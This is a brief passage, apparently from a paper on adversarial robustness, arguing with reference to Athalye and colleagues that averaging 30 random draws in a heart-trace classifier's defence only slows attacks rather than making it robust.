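As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence is not more robust just because each adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. Averaging 30 draws makes an attack take about 30 times as long, which inconveniences the evaluator but hinders only slightly someone who wants to alter a single heart trace.
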